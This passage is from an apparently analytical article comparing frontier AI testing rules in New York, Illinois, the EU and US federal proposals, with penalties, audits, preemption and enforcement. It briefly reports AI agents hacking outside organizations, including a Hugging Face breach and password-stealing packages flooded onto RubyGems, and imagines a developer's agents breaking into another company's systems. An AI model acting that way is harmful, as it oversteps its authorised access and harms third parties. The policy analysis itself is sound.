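- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. It also pays a share of the regulator's costs.
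- A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, can write rules to implement the Act.

The disclosure statement resembles a license, but it covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The Act doesn't give the office an express power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The office's rulemaking power may be more useful, because it allows the office to consider extra reporting or publication requirements. The office could perhaps make developers publish how many days they spent testing each model. It would be harder to argue that the office can use this power to order the tests themselves.

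New York defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, so it would be just as unclear whether a company had to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face. The Act also lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, so an employee who reported that managers had cut a test short would have to rely on other laws.

### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds. The version that the Senate passed also has New York's 72-hour deadline, its penalties and a similar disclosure statement, which developers must renew every year. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Unlike New York, Illinois protects whistleblowers much as California does. It also requires large developers to publish their test summaries in a machine-readable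 format, which would help outsiders compare companies.

The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the audits and the duty to have a framework start a year later. For most of the largest developers, Illinois will therefore add little in 2027 to what California and New York already require.

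From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted versions of the published documents and any other material it reasonably needs. It reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

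The main attraction of the Illinois law is that audits could make violations more likely to be caught. Compliance includes following the framework, so an auditor should discover if a company promised two weeks of biology tests but ran them for only three days. In the five-lab example, a lab with a one in four chance of being caught needed a penalty of more than 44 to deter it. If audits raised that chance to nine in ten, a penalty of just over 12 would be enough.

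But an auditor can hold a company only to its own framework, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily. Certification in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had a similar weakness. The Illinois audits have one advantage over that program because a court can fine a company for breaking its framework.

### Europe's duty to test

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add models trained with less computation if it considers them equally consequential. The Act has no revenue threshold. Most Claude models released in 2026 were below the American computation threshold, but the European rules presumptively apply to any of them above 10^25 operations.

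Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, or red-teaming, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Article 55 doesn't specify a set of questions, a number of days or a passing score.

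The Code of Practice specifies much of what Article 55 leaves open. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and its chapter on safety and security covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs this chapter agrees to do the following.

- **Evaluate before release.** The company completes a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the EU market, with lighter tests during development. It must try to bring out the model's full abilities. METR found no provision for this in xAI's framework, but xAI accepted it by signing the chapter.
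- **Use outside evaluators.** Independent experts test the model as well as the company's own staff. The company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.
- **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The company sets criteria in advance and proceeds only if the model meets them.
- **Report to the AI Office.** This is the part of the Commission that supervises AI models. The company sends it a detailed report on the model, including the evaluations and the reasons for release, by the launch date. In some cases it can send an interim report first and finish the full one within 15 business days.

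The Code is therefore the only one of these documents that makes outside testing the usual practice. It also calls for a company to hold back a model that fails the company's own criteria. Yet signing is voluntary, and the Code does not bind companies or courts, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not simply for breaking the Code.

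### What binds a company that didn't sign?

The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it accepted the same terms on testing as the others. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list either.

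A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey Article 55 if it puts a covered model on the EU market. It has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. Signing makes compliance easier to show. Non-signers also miss out on the legal certainty signers get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi wrote that signers could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

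The difference would matter most if Meta released a model without any outside testing. Meta could point out that Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators. The Commission could reply that a state-of-the-art evaluation includes them, and that most of Meta's competitors had agreed to use them. No court has settled this. The Commission's argument becomes stronger as more companies follow the Code, because their practice helps show what the state of the art is.

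### Has the AI Office used its powers?

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand information and access to a model for its own evaluations, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It prefers to start with informal talks about compliance. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

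The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the questions covered security, monitoring of released models and how much access developers gave outside evaluators (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She didn't name the companies.

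In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organizations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November, the Commission had asked them for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

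No fine, compulsory evaluation or recall had become public by early December. In September, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of a recall, but only for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The office also has limited capacity, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter, three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the means to check those declarations.

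The investigation has exposed a gap in the Act, which applies to models on the EU market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that its research exemption excludes models still being tested, and an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. LawAI answers that the Act covers the whole incident because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, while the incident was under way. Some legal scholars go further and argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, though the rules can be enforced only after its launch.

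Another weakness is the definition of a serious incident, which covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI points out that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission interprets the duty more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Code includes them too. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, although California's emergency office said it fell short of the state's reporting threshold. The European duty caught more than California's, but it still left OpenAI room to decide what counted. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident in May, in which its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some of them designed to steal passwords.

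### The four sets of rules compared

The table shows the rules for a large developer once all of them are in force in 2028. It separates what the EU's Act requires of everyone from what the Code adds for signers.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Framework, and a report on each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California, with machine-readable summaries | Act: no public test report. Code: full report to the AI Office, public summaries where needed |
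| Follow one's own policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a yearly audit | Code: yes |
| Run tests | No particular test | No particular test | No particular test | Act: yes, including adversarial tests |
| Admit outside testers | No, only disclose their role | No, only disclose their role | No, though an auditor checks compliance | Code: yes, with exceptions. Act: the Commission can demand access |
| Withhold a failing model | Only if the company's policy requires it | Only if the company's policy requires it | Only if the company's policy requires it | Code: yes, by the company's own criteria. Act: the Commission can restrict or recall it |
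| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ far more than the duties. The maximum European fine is 3 percent of a year's revenue, or about 11 days' worth. For OpenAI, that would be roughly $1.2 billion at the rate of its third quarter of 2026. The $3 million penalty for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois is about 40 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. A 1 in 150 chance of paying the European maximum would outweigh the $7.6 million that OpenAI gained in the earlier example by skipping a week of tests. However, the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to impose the maximum for one skipped test.

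### One release under all four

Suppose that in January 2028 Alder, the imaginary developer with $700 million in yearly revenue, starts training a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Alder has signed the Code and plans to sell the model in all three states and in Europe.

*Training.* Alder must tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 operations. New York and Illinois require only that Alder's disclosure statement be up to date, and California requires no notice. The European Union is the strictest because the Commission learns about the particular model long before launch.

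In April, Alder's engineers begin using the unfinished model to write code. California, New York and Illinois all require Alder to submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, normally every three months. California lets Alder choose another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois are slightly stricter because Alder needs their agreement to change the schedule. The European Union's requirements are uncertain here because the model isn't on the market.

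Europe is strictest on testing. Under the state laws, Alder must run the tests its framework promises. Under the AI Act, it must evaluate the model even if the framework promises nothing. The Code adds outside evaluators and tests for harmful manipulation, which the states' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

*The decision to release.* The tests show that the model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen. If Alder's framework allows release with monitoring, none of the states forbids it. The Code requires Alder to show that the remaining risk is acceptable by Alder's own criteria, and the Commission can later demand stronger safeguards or a recall. Europe is again the strictest, though lenient criteria would make the first check much weaker.

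On launch day, the public gets more information under the state laws than under the EU's rules. The states require Alder to publish summaries of its assessments and their results, and Illinois also requires these to be machine-readable. The EU's AI Office receives a much fuller report, but the public may never see it.

In October, after launch, Alder's agents break into another company's systems without injuring anyone. New York and Illinois have the shortest reporting deadline, 72 hours, but this incident may not meet their definition. The Code gives Alder five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so Europe's rule is stricter in practice despite its longer deadline. If the agents had caused a death through loss of control, New York and Illinois would be stricter, because the Code allows ten days to report a death.

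Only Illinois sends in an auditor, who checks Alder yearly and may find that it skipped part of its promised testing. For skipping it, Alder could be fined up to $1 million in each state for a first violation. If its conduct also breached the AI Act, the European fine could reach $21 million.

Alder's next model uses 8 × 10^25 operations but is better at hacking. No state requires a transparency report for it, but the European Union requires the full evaluation again.

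### Does the strictest rule become the floor everywhere?

If a company builds one testing process for the whole world, that process has to satisfy the strictest government in whose market the company wants to sell. Americans would then benefit from tests required by European law, even without an American law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this pattern the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It is strongest when a company can't easily make a separate version of its product for the strict market.

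AI testing fits that condition fairly well. A developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries, so any danger it finds in a biology test for the AI Office is also present in the model it sells in California. Once the developer has paid for the test, it saves nothing by ignoring the result elsewhere. The other duties are much easier to confine to one place. A company can send a report to Brussels without sending it to Sacramento, and it can undergo an audit in Illinois without undergoing one in Europe.

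A company can also release a model in America first. The European evaluation would then only have to be ready by the European launch, too late to count as pre-deployment testing for American users. In July 2024, Meta said it would keep its next multimodal Llama models out of the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main concern was data protection, but the case shows that a large developer may be willing to release a model in some markets and not others.

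Several law firms treat the single process as a fact within the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. The economic logic is sound, because Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and few developers would give that up. But these are lawyers' predictions, and two of the three laws haven't taken effect. The predictions also concern frameworks and public reports, for which the three states' requirements are already nearly the same.

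Evidence from the companies is mixed. The leading developers publish one system card for each model, and the Future of Life Institute found that five of them had expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Both facts are consistent with each company using a single process for every jurisdiction. But Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, and the April 2026 version of Google's framework, published months after Google signed the Code, still involves outside experts only where Google considers it appropriate. If Google had adopted the European rule on outside evaluators as its general policy, it would probably have said so there, though it may do more in practice than it promises.

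The American states enforce only what a developer's framework contains, so they can't hold a developer to tests it runs but hasn't promised there. Suppose Alder hires outside evaluators for every model to satisfy the AI Office, but doesn't mention them in its American framework. Californians benefit from the tests for as long as Alder runs them. If Alder stopped, the Commission might object, but California would have no promise to enforce. If Alder had instead written in that framework that it follows the Code of Practice for every frontier model, California's Attorney General could sue it for failing to do so.

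Companies can include such a sentence in the framework SB 53 requires, since the framework must describe how the developer incorporates international standards. But they also have a reason to leave it out, because three American states can penalize them for breaking any European commitment they copy into the framework.

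## Can state requirements survive Washington, the courts and foreign competition?

As far as is publicly known, no federal statute or court ruling had displaced SB 53 by early December 2026. Congress could still override it and the New York and Illinois laws with one statute. A lawsuit over another California law threatens SB 53's requirements to publish information. States also cannot practically enforce their laws against some foreign developers that can reach American customers.

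### Why an executive order can't cancel a state law

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt state laws expressly by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find that a federal statute preempts a state law by implication if a company can't obey both, if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, or if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. A federal agency's rules can preempt state law too, but only within the powers Congress gave the agency.

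An executive order instructs the executive branch. The president can use one to direct federal lawyers to sue a state or to tell officials how to award grants, but not to repeal SB 53. Congress has not yet passed a statute on frontier testing that could conflict with SB 53.

Supporters of preemption therefore started with Congress. A 2025 budget bill contained a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

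President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for money from a federal broadband program that isn't needed to build networks. A state can keep its law and give up the money. It can also sue, since a president generally needs authority from Congress to add conditions to a grant.

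The pressure may already have had an effect in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already postponed the original law once, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive, but a state can weaken its own law to end a dispute it might have won.

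In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would preempt laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law and doesn't bind courts. The proposal also concerns the accuracy of AI systems, so it would not apply well to SB 53, which regulates what developers disclose, not how their models answer questions.

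### What would a federal law replace?

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the draft offered federal rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

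Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 23, was narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The bill doesn't define "new", so California might argue that SB 53 is exempt because it came first. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets, which would seriously weaken that argument.

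The text of Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) suggests the following results for SB 53.

| Part of SB 53 | Likely result under the July bill | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and transparency reports | Displaced | Similar duties, with minimum standards for frameworks |
| Follow the framework | Little left to enforce without the duty to publish one | Compliance, with a yearly outside audit |
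| Report critical safety incidents | Displaced | Reports within 72 hours, under a broader definition |
| Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Displaced along with the duties | Up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
| Protect whistleblowers | Probably survives, because it falls outside the three areas | None |

On paper, most of the federal replacements are stricter. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, but the July bill has no such condition. Under that bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach if the models involved were above the compute threshold. The bill would also apply framework duties to a company with revenue of only $50 million if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. SB 53 exempts that company until its yearly revenue passes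 $500 million.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive, because the bill spares generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. It is less clear whether a future state law ordering developers to run a particular test themselves would survive. Such a law would fall outside the three areas if it required no disclosure or outside check. But one of the bill's exceptions preserves state rules on using AI only if they impose no duties on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A company could cite that condition as evidence that Congress wanted to keep states out of testing.

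On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said the full text was still to come. Under such a rule, somebody has to decide which law is more protective. A 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but the comparison is harder when a state law has demanding audits and covers few companies, while the federal law has weaker audits and covers many.

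The current Congress ends in January 2027, and bills that it hasn't passed expire with it. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats will then control both chambers. That makes the broad preemption proposed in 2025 unlikely to pass. But Trump has asked for a single light standard, so he may veto a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. If neither side gives way, the state laws will stay in force.

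### Does Washington require any tests?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal body for testing frontier models. It works by agreement with developers. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release, though no statute required them to.

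A June 2026 executive order extended this voluntary approach. As Ropes & Gray (2026) explain, it directed officials to design a framework through which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- help choose those partners.

Officials set the threshold for a covered model through classified tests of hacking ability, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The tests may build on CAISI's existing evaluations (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A draft from May allowed the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14 (BGR, 2026). Under the signed order, nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance system, so a developer can refuse access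 and release its model anyway. Outsiders couldn't judge how thorough the tests were, because the White House still hadn't published the finished framework in September.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its four points focus on independent audits and strong internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories include Google and Meta, which later declined to sign the Paris Call, and xAI, which had not signed the 2023 White House commitments. But as with the 2023 commitments, a company can abandon the accord without paying a fine, because the obligation is only moral.

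None of these arrangements requires testing before release. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers would again be limited only by their own promises and by general laws on matters such as deception and negligence.

### xAI's First Amendment challenge

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Companies have this protection too, though courts have long let governments require some commercial disclosures, such as product warnings.

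xAI is using this argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they used to train generative AI. It sued on December 29, 2025, and asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. The court refused, and xAI appealed. The appeal was pending when Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* described the case.

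xAI makes three claims. It argues that AB 2013 unlawfully compels it to speak and discriminates against its viewpoint, that publishing trade secrets destroys its property, and that the law is too vague. A victory on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other transparency laws. SB 53, for example, already lets companies redact trade secrets.

The free-speech claim could reach much further, depending on how strictly the court examines the law.

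| Level of review | What the state generally has to show | Who favors it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly serves, without requiring much more speech than necessary | The lower court applied it |
| Rational basis | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest | California and its supporters |

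California says buyers need accurate information about AI products. That argument suits a rule about training data, but it would work less well for SB 53, which mainly protects people who may never use the model. To defend SB 53, the state would have to rely on public safety, which is a weightier interest but further from the usual reasons for requiring consumer disclosures.

Two earlier decisions by the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, give xAI some support. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the reporting requirement made companies give opinions on a contested subject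 and pushed them to censor their users.

SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk resemble the reports in the *NetChoice* case, since both ask a company to describe dangers in its own product. But SB 53 doesn't push developers to remove anybody's speech, and much of what it requires is factual, such as a score of 56% on a set of virology questions. The conclusion that a model's remaining risk is acceptable is closer to an opinion, so it is easier to challenge as compelled speech.

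The duties to publish frameworks and risk summaries are therefore the parts of SB 53 most vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge. Confidential incident reports to the state are probably safer, and the whistleblower protections hardly depend on compelled speech. If a court struck down only the duty to publish a framework, the state would also lose much of its power to make companies follow one.

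Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group supporting California in the appeal, expects the state to win. A spokesperson for another supporter, Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the case to an existential risk because a loss would be unlikely but very damaging. Both have an interest in the outcome, but the lower court's refusal to suspend AB 2013 fits their prediction. A loss for California would not automatically end the laws elsewhere, because Ninth Circuit rulings don't bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois, but it would give companies there a persuasive precedent.

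### May one state regulate a national market?

Opponents of state AI laws also argue that California is governing the whole country. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. A court can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits.

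The best reply comes from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers there bore most of the cost. The Supreme Court still rejected the industry's challenge, and held that a state law isn't almost automatically invalid just because it has practical effects outside the state.

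SB 53 looks easier to defend in some ways. It applies the same thresholds to developers from every state, many of the largest developers are based in California, and leading companies already publish most of the documents it requires. But the pork law applied to sales in California, while SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, without saying that it must do business in the state. A developer with no office or customers in California would therefore have a strong objection, though the same objection from OpenAI or Google would be weak.

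### When does SB 53 reach a foreign company?

Under SB 53, a Chinese or French company that passes the thresholds has the same duties as an American one, but California can enforce them only if its courts have jurisdiction over the company. This generally requires that the company has directed business at California and that the lawsuit is connected to that business. Selling subscriptions to Californians would probably be enough.

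The compute threshold may exclude many foreign models before jurisdiction matters. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of training compute is

*6 × active parameters × training tokens*

For V3 this gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold. Newer Chinese models may have used far more, but efficient training could keep even very capable models below the threshold.

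Downloadable (open-weight) models complicate enforcement further. Suppose an imaginary Chinese developer, Cedar, trains a model above the threshold and posts its weights online. SB 53 treats making a model available for copying as deploying it, so Cedar must publish a transparency report. Who else has duties depends on what happens to the model after its release.

| What happens to Cedar's model | Who has duties under SB 53? | Main obstacle to enforcement |
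|---|---|---|
| Cedar sells access to Californians | Cedar | Finding money to collect |
| An American cloud company hosts the unmodified model | Cedar, not the host | Showing that Cedar directed its business at California |
| An American company fine-tunes the model and sells the result | Cedar for the original, and perhaps the American company for its version | Deciding whether the American company "has trained" a frontier model |

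The last case is unclear because SB 53 counts compute from both the original training run and later changes that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. California could argue that Cedar's compute counts toward the American company's total. The company could reply that it did only a little training of its own. If the company wins, nobody California can easily regulate is responsible for testing the modified model.

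Even if California won a penalty against Cedar, it might never collect the money. The state could try to seize Cedar's American bank accounts or money that American customers owe the company. If Cedar had neither, California would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the penalty, and courts generally don't enforce another country's fines. It would also make little sense to spend heavily on foreign litigation to recover $1 million. California could collect much more easily from a company like Alibaba, which runs data centers in Silicon Valley.

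The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the federal government more power over hosts. If the commerce secretary suspended a dangerous model, the order would also bind anyone who knew about the order and acted together with the developer. It would normally cover modified versions of the model. An American cloud company with a contract to host Cedar's model might have to stop hosting it, but a stranger who had downloaded the weights could argue that they weren't acting together with Cedar.

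### How much pressure can an uncovered developer exert?

Foreign competition would threaten American testing most if a developer not covered by the law could take customers from companies that delay a release to test. How many customers it could take depends largely on how far its best model lags behind the leading American ones.

Suppose an American developer has a three-month lead over every rival not covered by the state laws. It could spend 27 days on tests and repairs, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and still launch about two months before any of those rivals had a comparable model. Its closest competitors would be other American developers, which the laws do cover. If the lead were only three weeks, the same delay would let a rival outside the laws launch first. A developer with a large overall lead could also have a smaller lead in a particular skill.

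Companies further from the frontier are less protected from competition. A developer whose model is no better than one anyone can download has no lead that would give it time for testing. Still, a one-time test adds little to the price of a model with millions of users. Safeguards that run with every request cost more and can annoy customers, so competition may lead companies to weaken those first.

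The competitor clauses could let foreign competition weaken safeguards more directly, because OpenAI and Google could, without breaking SB 53, relax their own safeguards by citing a foreign developer's unprotected model.

### One national rule or state laws first?

Supporters of a national rule argue that AI is a national market and that a company shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

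Other supporters want a national rule for safety reasons. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the June draft would turn the leading state protections into nationwide standards. The federal government also has classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no state can match. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

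Those who want states to act first reply that Congress has had years to pass a law on frontier AI and hasn't done so. They see preemption without strong federal duties as deregulation. EPIC described the White House's March proposal as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". States can also try different rules and let Congress copy the ones that work. The FRONTIER Act partly supports this, since its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's and its yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois.

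The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is much stronger for AI law in general than for frontier testing. Most of the 131 laws in CCIA's count deal with other subjects, and the three states' rules for frontier developers are nearly the same. Chinese competition isn't a reason to prefer a national rule either, because a strict federal law would burden American developers just as a strict state law does. Supporters of a national rule have stronger arguments in the states' limited expertise and the possibility that future state laws may differ more.

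Trahan's floor would give people in every state a minimum level of protection without creating the single set of rules the industry wants. In July, when the bill still offered companies protection from stricter state laws, her office quoted nine organizations praising it, but CCIA was not among them.

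## Should the law require particular tests and outside checks?

California adopted two laws on outside checks of AI models in September 2026, but neither requires developers to have their models checked. Governor Gavin Newsom has since proposed much stronger rules, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, wants to build on them. Whether the proposed rules would improve on SB 53 depends on how well anyone can test a model and on who does the testing.

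### California's new laws and proposals

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Signed September 9, takes effect January 1, 2027; optional for developers | The agency that approves verifiers, and the verifiers it approves |
| AB 1405 | Signed September 9; ban on unregistered auditors starts January 1, 2029 | AI auditors |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | In force since September 18 | State agencies |
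| Recommendations of November 18 | Proposed | Nobody |
| Executive order announced on December 1 | Planned, not yet issued | State agencies, if Newsom signs it |
| OpenAI's changes to SB 53 | Proposed | Nobody |

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates a class of state-approved checkers called independent verification organizations. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how organizations can earn that status. Applicants must show their expertise and list the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Approved organizations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result.

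The law does not require developers to hire a verifier, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". It also does not specify when an assessment should happen, so a company could release a model and bring in a verifier months later.

A developer that volunteers gains little. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit done to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier versions of the bill offered much more. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes one that gave developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm from a certified model. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut.

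Suppose a certified model from Alder, the imaginary developer in earlier examples, helps someone attack a hospital, and the hospital sues. With immunity, the hospital would lose no matter how careless Alder had been. With a presumption, it would need enough evidence of carelessness to overcome the certificate. Under the final law, Alder can show the court its audit, and the hospital can reply that the auditor never tested for hacking.

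AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. An auditor can't audit a company if a financial or personal tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The state can remove auditors that break the rules from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a laboratory that only runs biology tests on models may not have to register.

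Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom told the agency to work faster. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* moves the deadline for the verification rules to May 1, 2027, and the one for the registry to December 1, 2027. An order can hurry an agency, but it can't bring forward the legal ban on unregistered auditors. Newsom also asked for advice on four possible changes to the law:

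- placing verifiers inside the largest developers' labs;
- requiring independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verifier would keep testing;
- making developers report more cases in which they lose control of a model.

In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) noted that the order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

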